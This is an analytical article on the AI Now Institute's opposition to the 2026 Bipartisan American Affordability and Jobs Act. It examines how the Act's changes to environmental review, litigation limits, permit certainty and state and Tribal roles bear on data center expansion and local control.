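# The AI Now Institute's Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

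## What did AI Now tell Congress, and about what law?

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) is a US law of nearly 500 pages that changes how federal agencies review and approve energy and infrastructure projects. On 13 November 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the AI industry and its effects on the public, urged Congress to reject the bill. President Trump signed it on 3 December. The institute objected to what the Act would do for data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Data centers use a lot of electricity, so a law that makes power plants and power lines easier to approve may also make data centers easier to build.

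The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) has three numbered points:

1. A vote for the Act is a vote for a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry.
2. The Act "preempts the few levers" with which local, state and Tribal authorities can hold big technology companies to account.
3. The Act greatly speeds up the spread of AI data centers and gives the public only "token ratepayer protections" in exchange.

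Preemption is the displacement of state or local law by federal law. If Congress passed a statute forbidding counties to ban data centers, a county's ban would have no force. Ratepayers are the households and businesses that pay a utility for electricity. They matter here because a utility that builds new plants and lines to serve a data center may recover some of the cost from all its other customers.

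AI Now closed by arguing that voters had rejected the AI buildout the week before and had elected representatives who champion data center moratoria, which are temporary bans on approving or building new data centers. Congress, it wrote, could now "do the bidding of Silicon Valley and special interests" or stand with local communities. *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices* (Gumm, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the Act on 19 November, six days after the statement.

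The announcement states each of the three points as a one-sentence conclusion. Johnson (2026), in *Turn Off the BAAJA AI-Bailout Bulldozer*, a newsletter hostile to the Act, quoted a longer passage from AI Now on the bailout charge. In it, the institute described the moment as "incredibly precarious" for the AI market and named power as the industry's "biggest constraint". It argued that the Act would change the law so that AI companies could get more power, sooner. That would help them "double down on their speculative bets", with harm to the economy, democracy and the environment that AI Now called unacceptable.

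The bailout charge depends on the claim about data center growth. If the Act does not get electricity to data centers any faster, it isn't rescuing anyone. Even if it does, that alone doesn't make it a bailout, since plenty of laws help industries that are in no trouble. In its recommendations to federal policymakers, the AI Now Institute defines a bailout as "financial or other support" that a government gives to a company or industry to prevent its collapse. The words "or other" allow looser rules to count as well as money. AI Now's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business* had already used the term this broadly, listing "regulatory changes" alongside public funds as ways the government is already protecting AI companies from a downturn.

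Others had already raised AI Now's complaints about local control and data center growth before it issued its statement. *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), a letter to Congress of 13 October from 185 organizations, called the Act a "massive power grab by Big Tech and the fossil fuel industry" and objected that it would bring more gas plants and pipelines, weaken the say of states and Tribes over projects that affect their waters, and limit lawsuits. Chow's TIME article *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway'* (2026), published three days before AI Now's statement, reported similar warnings from environmentalists. The bailout charge was a theme AI Now had been pressing since at least June. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) was less critical of the data center provisions, calling them "neither all good nor all bad".

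### The institute and its earlier demands

The AI Now Institute was founded in 2017 and has been independent since mid-2022. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are its co-executive directors. The institute describes its work as policy research aimed at steering AI away from commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in very few companies. It also says it looks for "actionable policy windows" and acts in them with a coalition of allies. A major bill heading to a vote is such a window, and the statement is best read as advocacy by researchers.

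The institute's leaders are also well connected. The Federal Trade Commission, the US regulator for competition and consumer protection, invited them to advise it on AI in 2021, and Myers West served there as a senior adviser. In October 2026 AI Now and the media organization More Perfect Union hosted a "People's AI Assembly" in New York. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's data center moratorium there, according to coverage collected on AI Now's *Press* page.

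The institute takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies, and relies on foundations. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, lists five as of June 2024: Luminate, the Omidyar Network, and the Ford, Mozilla and Open Society foundations. Some of this money comes indirectly from technology, since Pierre Omidyar, who founded the first two, made his fortune with eBay, but none of the five builds AI data centers.

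AI Now had settled its position on data centers well before the Act existed. Brennan and Finn (2025) consulted dozens of community groups and organizers for *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, which sets out ways for state and local officials to stop "rampant" data center expansion. The AI Now Institute then wrote companion recommendations for Congress and federal agencies. The boldest is a national moratorium, which would temporarily halt the approval and construction of new data centers while state and local governments passed rules to protect their residents.

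AI Now argues for acting nationally because towns and counties, which can pass their own moratoria, face a collective action problem. If one town accepts a data center, electricity bills can go up for every customer in the utility's service region, including people who had no vote on it. A developer that is turned down can try the next town. AI Now cites a project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected people who share the same air and water.

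AI Now also asked Congress to repeal tax breaks such as 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of data center equipment in the year it buys it. It wanted any future federal investment in AI companies to carry enforceable conditions that benefit the public, and it wanted Congress to announce in advance that it will not rescue AI companies that fail. It also called for a ban on private data centers on federal land. Failing that, it would accept only publicly owned ones that serve public research, run on renewable power and make payments in place of local taxes.

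AI Now also asked Congress to leave permits for data centers under state and local control. It was already worried about this, warning that the White House was preparing to ask for a federal framework that would override state and local AI laws, and that the request would extend to "generally applicable permitting reforms" for data center infrastructure. A reader with that warning in mind would be suspicious of any large permitting bill.

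Myers West took the bailout argument to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In her testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Myers West (2026) told senators that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion that year, and that the industry was taking on more and more debt to pay for its data centers. Meanwhile, she said, the government was reducing the companies' risk. Her examples included federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers, and federal land set aside for building data centers. She said a bailout had "arguably already begun" and that Congress should investigate and stop it. The testimony does not depend on BAAJA, which no one had yet introduced. AI Now already had its theory of the bailout when it applied it to the Act five months later. The charge could still be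 right, but the case for it has to come from the Act's own provisions.

### The Act

Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, introduced the Act on 30 September 2026 as S. 5653. Her three co-sponsors were Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. The four are the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of two Senate committees. Division A of the Act covers the business of one, the Committee on Environment and Public Works, and Division B covers that of the other, the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. Both divisions deal with permitting, the government reviews and approvals that a project needs before it can be built. Maloney (2026), an opponent of the Act, writes in the newsletter *The AI Land Grab Behind America's "Affordability" Bill* that the sponsors promoted it as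 an urgent measure that would modernize the grid, cut utility bills and get clean energy built faster.

The two divisions contain seven titles, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarizes section by section. Division A's four titles amend the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), under which federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. They also add limits on withdrawing or stalling permits, which the Act calls "project certainty". Division B's three titles cover electric transmission (the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances), energy permitting and historic preservation. The energy permitting title contains smaller measures on geothermal power, hydropower, offshore energy, mining and the leasing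 of federal land. The Congressional Research Service says only that the changes would "potentially expedite" infrastructure projects.

### Who decides whether a data center gets built

The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), in the text its sponsors released in September, lists 71 sections after the opening one in its table of contents. None has "data center" or "artificial intelligence" in its heading. The closest are section 2107, on "ratepayer protection", and section 2114, on collecting data about "computational load entities". Opponents call the act a gift to the data center industry. The absence of these terms from the headings is less surprising given how little Congress has to do with the most basic decision about a data center, which is whether it may be built on a particular piece of land.

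Local governments make that decision. A company that wants to build on farmland outside a town normally needs the consent of a city or county, whose zoning board or elected council decides what kinds of buildings can go where, how large they can be and how close to houses. Local governments can also limit a project's water use, and the AI Now Institute advises them to pass ordinances that do so. Some have gone further and temporarily stopped all approvals. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports such moratoria at the county, city and Tribal levels, and says at least 15 states are considering similar measures. State legislators introduced more than 300 bills to regulate the buildout in the first half of 2026.

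Next the company needs electricity, which involves the state. The power industry calls a big AI data center a large load, meaning a customer that needs enough power to require changes to the grid, such as a new substation, stronger lines, or perhaps a new power plant. The local utility makes those changes. In most of the country, a state utility commission then decides what the utility may charge for them and how to split the bill between the data center and everyone else. In many states, the commission or another state body must also approve the new plants and lines. A commission has no power over zoning, but it can make a project much less attractive by setting a high price or strict terms for service.

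The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, which are sales to utilities and other resellers. The boundary between FERC's authority and the states' is harder to draw when a data center connects directly to the transmission system, or when it sits beside a power plant and takes electricity directly from it, an arrangement called colocation. AI Now had asked for clear federal rules on colocation, fearing that data centers would otherwise take the output of nearby plants and leave other customers with higher prices and a less reliable grid.

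Other federal agencies have a say only where a project needs an "authorization" from them. The Act defines the term broadly to include leases, rights-of-way, licenses, permits and any other administrative decision that federal law requires for the project to go ahead. A data center on dry private land may need no federal authorization for the building itself, but a developer who has to fill in a wetland will usually need a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The infrastructure that feeds a data center needs federal authorization far more often. A long transmission line may cross a national forest, and an interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from FERC. This is why the 185 organizations wrote so much about pipelines and gas plants in a letter about data centers. A federal permitting law can affect a data center considerably without changing the zoning board's vote.

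Federal land is the exception to most of this. Local zoning rules generally do not apply to public infrastructure there, and the land is exempt from state and local taxes, so a county that objects to a data center there has much less leverage. In April 2025, a year and a half before Capito introduced the Act, the Department of Energy identified 16 of its sites as possible locations for data centers and other AI infrastructure.

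## How does the Act change the approval of large projects?

Division A of the Act applies to almost any project that needs federal authorization, including gas pipelines, wind farms and highways. It changes environmental review before approval and lawsuits afterward, and it limits the government's power to revoke an approval.

### Environmental review before the Act

NEPA applies to any "major federal action", which can include granting a permit to a private company. The law is purely procedural, so an agency may conclude that a pipeline will do serious damage and still approve it, as long as it has studied the damage properly and no other law forbids the project.

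There are three levels of review:

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect, such as routine maintenance. The agency checks that the project fits the category and goes no further.
- An environmental assessment is a shorter study of whether the effects could be significant. If they couldn't, the agency issues a finding of no significant impact and the review ends.
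- An environmental impact statement is a detailed study of a project with significant effects and of the alternatives to it. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and then issues a final version.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that about 95 percent of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1 percent were full impact statements. That small share includes many of the biggest pipelines, power lines and mines.

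Opponents of a project could then sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. NEPA set no deadline for suing, so they had six years, the general limit for such suits according to the America First Policy Institute's *Revisiting Judicial Review*. A judge who found the review inadequate could cancel the approval, and construction had to wait while the agency redid the review.

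A data center needs a NEPA review only when it needs a federal decision, so a building on dry private land usually doesn't need one. It does if the company leases federal land, fills a wetland that federal law protects, or takes federal money on terms that give an agency real control over the project. Even then, the review may be slight. The Army Corps of Engineers has general permits that approve categories of work in advance, and a developer whose plans fit one doesn't need an individual permit.

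A review of the pipeline or power line that serves a data center probably does not have to cover the data center itself. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer who opposes the Act, describes the leading case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in a memo of 30 October 2026. The Supreme Court held that the impact statement for an oil-carrying railway did not have to consider the drilling at one end or the refining at the other. By the same reasoning, an agency that approves a gas pipeline would probably not have to study the data center that uses electricity generated from the gas.

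### From S. 5653 to H.R. 2347

Trump signed a slightly different text from the one Capito introduced. On 7 November the four sponsors released a substitute (a full replacement text), describing the changes as "clarifying, conforming, and technical edits" in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Lee, Capito, Heinrich, and Whitehouse Release Substitute Amendment* (2026). The Senate then put its final version into H.R. 2347, an unrelated tax bill that the House had already passed, and the House accepted the result without changes. The House Rules Committee's *Senate amendment to H.R. 2347* (2026) therefore contains the text of the law. The law still includes part of the tax bill. LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025), which tracks the bill's progress, lists an income tax exclusion for certain damages that people receive over sexual acts.

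"Technical edits" fairly describes the changes to the NEPA provisions, but not all of the changes. Bookbinder reviewed the substitute two days after its release in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). He found that the central NEPA and Endangered Species Act changes had survived intact and that the sponsors had retreated from most of their procedural changes to historic preservation. In his view, the project certainty title had become worse. The trade publication Joule Post's account of the signed law, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), describes the same main limits on NEPA lawsuits that Bookbinder found in the September bill.

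### Fewer reviews, and narrower ones

The Act speeds up approval partly by requiring fewer reviews. Section 1102 of the September text lengthened the list of actions that do not count as a major federal action. According to the summary of the Senate-passed version that LegiList reproduces, the final bill narrows the triggers for review and exempts more types of projects. Two of the new exclusions are for reconductoring, which means replacing the wires on an existing power line with better ones, and for expanding a gas pipeline's capacity within its existing right-of-way.

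R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) defends both exclusions by arguing that these projects have already satisfied NEPA. R Street, a free-market think tank, supports the Act with some reservations. Its argument works well for the land, which the original project has already disturbed, but less well for the gas, since a pipeline with more capacity may have effects that nobody studied the first time.

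Agencies can also make more use of exclusions that already exist. They have been able to adopt one another's exclusions since 2023, a practice covered by section 1108 of the September text. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1105 would let an agency combine two or more exclusions to cover one project, such as one for a substation and another for its access road. The section rules out combining overlapping exclusions that depend on limits of size, acreage or cost, presumably to stop developers from splitting a large project into parts small enough to be exempt. Once the lead agency has chosen the level of review, the other agencies have to accept its choice.

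Section 1105 also lets a state, Tribal or other federal review replace a NEPA review. Bookbinder objects that nothing in the bill requires the replacement review to be good. The Congressional Research Service describes the replacements as "functionally equivalent" to NEPA reviews. That is a standard, but its effect will depend largely on who decides which reviews are equivalent.

In a less noticed change, an agency no longer has to consider scientific or technical research that comes out after it announces a review. Bookbinder points out that the announcement can come years before the deadline for public comments on an impact statement, so an agency could disregard a study that a member of the public submits on time. He sees no reason for the rule except to keep out bad news about projects. But a cutoff also prevents new studies from restarting a review indefinitely, though it could have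 come much later, for instance at the close of the comment period.

The final bill sets deadlines of one year for some reviews and two years for others, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 had already given agencies one year for an environmental assessment and two for an impact statement. The 2023 law did not address lawsuits, as the Business Council for Sustainable Energy notes in a brief on permitting law. Lawsuits are the part of the process that the new Act changes most.

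The September bill did more to enforce the deadlines. According to Bookbinder, it let an applicant go to court over any step leading to the final review or the permit decision. If an agency missed a deadline, the senior career staff responsible had to spend at least half of each workweek fixing the failure, and the agency's head could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business. Bookbinder called these penalties "somewhat bizarre" and doubted that they were constitutional.

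Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act requires a separate review, in which a federal agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service to ensure that a project is not likely to jeopardize a protected species. The rules allowed 90 days for a formal consultation and another 45 for the written opinion, with extensions. According to Joule Post, the new law shortens these timelines and links them to the NEPA deadlines, so the two reviews should finish together. Section 1302 of the September text makes this change.

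Section 1304 goes further by letting the Interior Department hand its consultation duties to states. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the country to build infrastructure faster, presents this as a remedy for slow consultations in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Bookbinder overstates the effect when he calls it the "effective repeal" of the Endangered Species Act in any state that doesn't care about protecting species, because the department would first have to choose to give up its role. But the wording he quotes allows a transfer based on a state's "current or future" capability, so a state might get the job before it has hired the biologists to do it.

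### The 150-day limit and what courts can do

An opponent now has 150 days to challenge a NEPA review in court, down from six years. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) incorrectly gives the old limit as five years. Friends of the Earth's *Final Summary and Analysis of Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024* (2024) criticized the same 150-day limit in a permitting bill that failed two years before BAAJA.

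Cutting the deadline to sue from six years to 150 days probably matters less than the other changes to lawsuits. Bookbinder, who dislikes nearly everything else in the title, says the cut is "not as much of a problem as it may seem". Groups that have followed a review know soon after it ends whether they want to sue, and they try to file quickly anyway. They also now start in a federal appeals court, where a one-page petition is enough to open the case. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that skipping the lower court could save developers time, though lawyers warn that it won't necessarily produce faster results. The deadline most hurts people who find out about a project late, such as a landowner who first hears of a pipeline when the surveyors arrive.

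That landowner, like any plaintiff, would also need to have commented during the review, and could sue only over an issue they had raised themselves. Previously, a plaintiff could rely on an issue that anyone had raised, because the agency had already had a chance to respond. Plaintiffs must also show "direct harm", a term that the September bill did not define. Joule Post reports that the comment requirement applies only to projects whose comment period falls after 3 December 2026, while the 150-day limit applies to any suit filed from that date on.

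The change with the largest consequences is that a court can no longer cancel an approval because the NEPA review behind it was inadequate. If the plaintiff wins, the court can only send the review back to the agency for correction, and in the meantime the approval stays in force and construction can continue. A judge also cannot issue a preliminary injunction (an order that stops work during the case) for a NEPA violation alone.

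Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that without meaningful remedies the law becomes virtually impossible to enforce, especially against officials who act in bad faith. Sankar writes for Earthjustice, a nonprofit that brings environmental lawsuits. Bookbinder similarly argues that an agency could write a two-page impact statement finding no significant effects from a coal plant in the middle of a poor neighborhood, and a court could do no more than ask for a longer statement.

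The best legal reply is an analysis of the Senate-passed text by Annatoyn, Martel and Shenkman (2026), lawyers at Arnold & Porter. C2ES Action, a climate group that supports the Act, commissioned it to answer a critical letter from 17 state attorneys general. The lawyers note that a permit must also satisfy the law under which the agency grants it. With some exceptions, courts keep their usual powers under those laws. Agencies will still need environmental analysis to defend their permits, so NEPA should remain a meaningful part of the record.

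That argument is persuasive for an agency that wants its decisions to hold up. It is less persuasive where the other law requires little attention to the environment, because the NEPA review may then be the only examination of the harm. But Bookbinder concedes that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA, since the agency usually reaches the same result the second time. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court also told judges to give agencies' reviews "substantial deference", a standard that the September bill wrote into the statute. The Act therefore removes a penalty that courts were already using less often, and its absence will matter most when an agency has put little effort into its review.

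### Project certainty

Under section 1401, a federal agency may not revoke, suspend or materially change a permit if that would interfere with building a project or running it at normal capacity. This applies to projects with non-federal sponsors, including private developers, states and cities. In the November substitute, the rule protects any permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026.

Supporters wanted to protect developers from the real risk that a new administration will withdraw permits from an industry it dislikes, such as wind power, after the developers have spent their money. The Institute for Progress calls this "political abuse" and says it threatens all infrastructure. It favors limiting what agencies can do to a permit and backing the limits with strong remedies. Bookbinder thinks these remedies would make an agency liable for billions of dollars if it can't prove that its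 action fits one of the exceptions, so he expects agencies to stop trying to act against permits.

Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) praises the bill's "very positive provisions" on the power grid and accepts that the certainty rules are probably meant for cases like wind farms. But it objects that the rules protect every kind of project and "cast permits in stone", with no exception for permits that an earlier administration issued unlawfully. If an agency approves a mine in violation of the law and nobody sues in time, the next administration may be unable to revoke the permit.

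The Arnold & Porter lawyers disagree, and the dispute depends mainly on section 1401(b)(1)(F), which exempts action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". Annatoyn and colleagues read this to include adopting and applying new general rules, so an agency could still tighten a pollution standard and hold existing projects to it. They add that inspections and most fines don't alter a permit, which answers Bookbinder's claim that the government could hardly enforce any law against a project with a permit. They also think courts are unlikely to protect permits that were never final or that the agency never disclosed.

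Almost everything an agency does is pursuant to some law. If courts read the exception as broadly as it is worded, an administration can cancel a wind farm by citing a statute, and developers lose their certainty. If judges read it more narrowly to avoid that result, the unlawful mine Earthjustice describes may be protected. The Arnold & Porter lawyers argue that the ban on changing permits is narrow because a broad phrase shouldn't make the specific terms around it meaningless. A developer's lawyer could use the same principle to narrow the exception. Nobody will know how much section 1401 protects until a court rules on the exception's scope.

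The title's other two sections, 1402 and 1403, are headed "Ensuring fairness for specific types of covered projects" and "Avoiding unreasonable delays in permitting" in the September text. According to TeenCivics, a website that summarizes bills for students, the September bill gave agencies one year to decide on permits for more than 40 types of energy project and let developers sue over delays. Under those rules, an administration that disliked solar power could not simply leave applications undecided.

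### A gas plant and its pipeline

Suppose a company wants to build a gas power plant on private land and supply it through a new pipeline. The pipeline stays within one state but crosses several miles of federal land and a few streams. The plant needs state and local approvals and perhaps no federal review. The pipeline needs a right-of-way from the agency that manages the federal land, and that decision is subject to NEPA. Because the route is new, the exclusion for expanding existing pipelines doesn't apply.

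| Step | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | One year for an assessment, two for an impact statement | The same |
| Endangered species consultation | 135 days, with extensions | Shorter, with a link to the NEPA deadline |
| Time to sue over the review | Six years | 150 days |
| First court | District court | Appeals court for the region |
| If the review is inadequate | The court could cancel the right-of-way and stop work | The agency corrects the review while work continues |
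| If a later administration objects | It could try to suspend or reopen the right-of-way | Section 1401 forbids this unless an exception applies |

If the review took the full two years and approval followed at once, opponents could previously sue under NEPA until eight years after the review began. Under the Act, the deadline is about two years and five months after the review began. Few opponents would have waited the full six years after approval, so the company may not finish the pipeline much sooner. But it can tell its lenders earlier that the right-of-way is safe from a NEPA suit, and even a suit filed in time can't stop the work on NEPA grounds.

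The stream crossings need approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, which has a general permit for gas pipelines. The Act doubles the maximum life of such permits from five years to ten. On Bookbinder's reading of the substitute, a court that finds that a Corps permit violates the Clean Water Act can order a remedy only for an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment. Opponents who can't use NEPA would therefore have little recourse under the Clean Water Act either. They could still sue under the laws that govern the federal land or protect endangered species. The state could do little about the crossings because, according to Bookbinder, the substitute exempts gas pipelines from state water quality certification, except for minor discharges at compressor stations.

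An interstate gas pipeline would be different, because the Natural Gas Act already requires opponents to challenge FERC's certificate directly in an appeals court on a short deadline. Opponents of the largest gas pipelines therefore never had six years to challenge the certificates.

### How long do reviews take?

The White House says the average permitting review for an energy project takes 4.5 years, a figure that Joule Post repeats. R Street gives the same average but specifies that it covers projects that needed a full environmental impact statement. A quarter of those statements took more than six years and 9.5 percent took more than ten.

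The 4.5-year average matches a 2020 count by the White House Council on Environmental Quality. The council measured the time from an agency's announcement of a review to its final decision, for impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. The reviews covered highways, forest plans and many other projects unrelated to energy. The median was 3.5 years, a year below the average, because a few very slow reviews pulled the average up. All of the reviews also came before the 2023 deadlines. The average is therefore a poor estimate for a typical energy project today, although it is sound for the slowest kind of review in the last decade.

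A second figure of 4.5 years measures the time from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the median power project built between 2018 and 2024 took about that long. The NEPA changes do not shorten grid studies.

Joule Post cites two studies on lawsuits. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that had completed full impact statements. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 for the others. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports permitting reform, studied 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average.

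The difference of 15 months is more useful than the 3.9 years, because it compares when projects opened. The 3.9 years come only from disputes that reached an appeals court, which are the ones that lasted, and a pending lawsuit doesn't always stop construction, although it can scare off lenders. Even the 15 months may exaggerate the effect of lawsuits, since opponents choose to sue over big and controversial projects that would have been slow anyway.

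Supporters also point to the money involved. The America First Policy Institute's *Building Energy Dominance* cites an estimate that projects worth $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion were in federal permitting in 2025. That figure covers all projects under review, including those on schedule, so it doesn't measure delay.

The evidence shows that some large projects, including clean energy projects, waited far too long. But these delays match what the Act changes less closely than supporters suggest. The 4.5 years is the time before approval, and for that stage the Act mostly keeps the deadlines that agencies have had since 2023. Its strongest measures, the limits on courts and on revoking permits, apply only after approval.

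## Does the Act take power away from states, local governments and Tribes?

Yes, but the Act mostly doesn't take away the powers communities use to stop data centers. It reduces state control over gas pipelines and long transmission lines, forbids one kind of state law, and gives federal officials more room to discount Tribal objections to projects near sacred sites. It leaves county zoning and data center moratoria in place.

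AI Now's second claim was that the Act "preempts the few levers" with which local, state and Tribal authorities can hold technology companies to account. "Preempts" is accurate for the transmission provisions, under which federal law overrides state law. It is less precise for the changes on water and historic sites, where Congress had given states and Tribes a role in federal decisions and has now reduced it. The distinction may not matter to a Tribe that loses its say, but it matters for a county, because a county's power over land comes from its state rather than Congress.

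### Water permits

Section 401 certification under the Clean Water Act gives states something close to a veto over projects that need a federal permit and may discharge into protected waters. The company must first ask the state to certify that the project will meet the state's water quality requirements. If the state refuses, the federal agency can't issue the permit. The state can also attach conditions, which become part of the federal permit. If the state doesn't act within the time allowed, which is at most a year, it can no longer block the permit or attach conditions. Tribes that the Environmental Protection Agency has approved to act as states do have the same power over their own waters.

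New York used this power in 2016 to block the Constitution Pipeline, which would have carried gas from Pennsylvania, and the developers abandoned the project four years later. Pipeline companies have long complained that states use water quality as a pretext for fighting fossil fuels, while states answer that digging a trench through hundreds of streams harms water quality.

Section 1202 changes the certification rules. A state could not repeat what New York did, because of the exemption for gas pipelines that Bookbinder found in the November substitute. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a supporter's summary, describes the bill's changes to the Clean Water Act and three other laws as "upholding standards of environmental review". That description is hard to accept for gas pipelines, because the exemption removes the state's review instead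 of speeding it up.

States also get fewer chances to influence smaller projects. They certify the Army Corps of Engineers' general permits when the Corps issues or renews them. The Act lets those permits last ten years instead of five, so a state may have to wait twice as long to revisit its decision.

The exemption Bookbinder describes is for pipelines, so a data center developer who needs an individual permit to fill a wetland must still go to the state. A state that wants to keep out new gas plants for data centers loses its best tool against the pipeline, but it can still use its own siting and air pollution rules against the plant. *Senate Permitting Bill* (Johansson, 2026) lists five major statutes that the bill changes, and the Clean Air Act is not among them. States issue most permits under that law, including those for the gas turbines and diesel generators that some data centers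 install on site.

### Sacred sites and Section 106

Many places that matter to Tribes are outside reservations, on ancestral land that now belongs to the federal government or private owners. A Tribe has no power to zone that land or refuse a permit there. Its main protection is often Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act, which requires a federal agency to consider a project's effects on historic places before approving it.

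The agency first identifies the historic places the project could affect, including those of religious and cultural importance to Tribes. It then decides whether the project would harm them. If so, it consults the state or Tribal historic preservation officer, any affected Tribes and others about how to avoid or reduce the harm. Moving a road or a pylon a few hundred feet may be enough.

Section 106 never gave Tribes a veto. An agency that thought a project would do no harm had to send its finding to the other parties, who had 30 days to object. If they objected, the agency had to keep talking with them or take the dispute to the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, an independent federal body. The agency had to consider the council's opinion but could reject it.

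Bookbinder found that in November the sponsors dropped most of their procedural changes to this process. Brent Leggs, president of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, still called the Senate-passed bill "deeply flawed". Buffalo's Fire's *Senate passes BAAJA legislation* (2026) quotes him as saying that it gave officials "broad discretion to subordinate historic preservation to other considerations" and let them "unilaterally determine" that a project would not harm historic places.

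The second change would weaken Tribes' bargaining position, even though agencies could already overrule them in the end. A Tribe's objection delayed the agency and made it defend its finding to an outside body, so the agency had a reason to agree to a different route. If officials can settle the question alone, they can still consult a Tribe, but they have less reason to make concessions.

*Split Vote* (Sheehan, 2026) reports Senator Heinrich's reply that the bill keeps required consultation, brings Tribes in earlier and adds money for preservation. Early consultation is a benefit because a power line is much easier to move before the developer has bought the land. The money also matters because Section 2302 of the September text covers grants for Tribal historic preservation officers, who have to answer every agency that consults them. But neither improvement replaces the ability to contest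 a finding of no harm. The Tribes can be right that consultation will count for less even though the law still requires it, as Heinrich says.

### Tribes as landowners, reviewers and plaintiffs

On Tribal land itself, a company that wants to run a pipeline or power line across a reservation has generally needed approval from both the Tribe and the Interior Department, which holds most such land in trust. Section 2212 concerns these rights-of-way, and its effect depends on which approval it makes easier to do without. Tribes would gain control over their land if Interior's approval were no longer needed, but losing the requirement for their own consent would be a very serious loss of sovereignty. The Tribal campaign against the Act concentrated on historic preservation, which suggests that the Act does not take away a Tribe's power to keep a pipeline off its reservation.

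A few provisions let Tribes and states do more. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Tribal or state review can replace a NEPA review if the two are equivalent. A Tribal or state agency can also now be the lead agency for a NEPA review if a federal law has given it authority to conduct that review, according to a summary of the substitute by the ENR and EPW Democrats, the Democratic members of the two Senate committees that wrote the Act. This helps governments that have the staff and legal authority to run a review, but not a Tribe that only wants a federal agency to listen to its concerns.

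The Act would also weaken Tribes' power to challenge permits in court. In 2020, after the Standing Rock Sioux sued, a federal judge canceled the permission for the Dakota Access oil pipeline to cross under a Missouri River reservoir near their reservation, because the Army Corps had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. An appeals court upheld the cancellation the next year but let the oil keep flowing. Under the Act's limits on lawsuits, a court that found the same NEPA violation would have to leave the permission in force.

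It will also be harder to persuade a later administration to withdraw a permit. In its analysis of the substitute, Earthjustice (2026) welcomes adding human health and the environment to one exception to the ban on changing permits. But the exception applies only to harm that is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". A Tribe that fears a mine will slowly dry up a spring would struggle to meet that test.

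### The Tribal objections

*BAAJA Advances, Despite Outcry from Tribal Nations and Advocates* (Wild, 2026) reported the day before the bill passed the Senate that Tribal leaders opposed it almost unanimously. Eleven Tribal groups, including the National Congress of American Indians, the All Pueblo Council of Governors and the Great Plains Tribal Chairman's Association, had issued a joint statement on 8 November, the day after the sponsors released their substitute. *Senate votes today on future of permitting reform bill* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026) quotes the groups' complaint that the bill "forces a false choice" between building infrastructure and protecting sacred places, waters and ancestral lands. Other Tribal organizations, including the Affiliated Tribes of Northwest Indians, asked Congress to remove the historic preservation title.

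The sponsors had presented the substitute as an answer to such concerns. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment*, Heinrich said that he had worked hard to include feedback from Tribes and that the bill would "strengthen Tribal consultation". Two days later he told reporters that the substitute strengthened consultation "dramatically".

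The National Association of Tribal Historic Preservation Officers signed the joint statement opposing the substitute, which makes it difficult to believe that the substitute improves on existing law. The association represents the people who carry out these reviews for Tribes and would receive the new grants, so it was as well placed as anyone to see an improvement. It had only a day to study the new text before the statement came out, but Tribal opposition didn't soften afterward. Buffalo's Fire also reported opposition from oil and gas Tribes, which might have expected to gain from faster permits.

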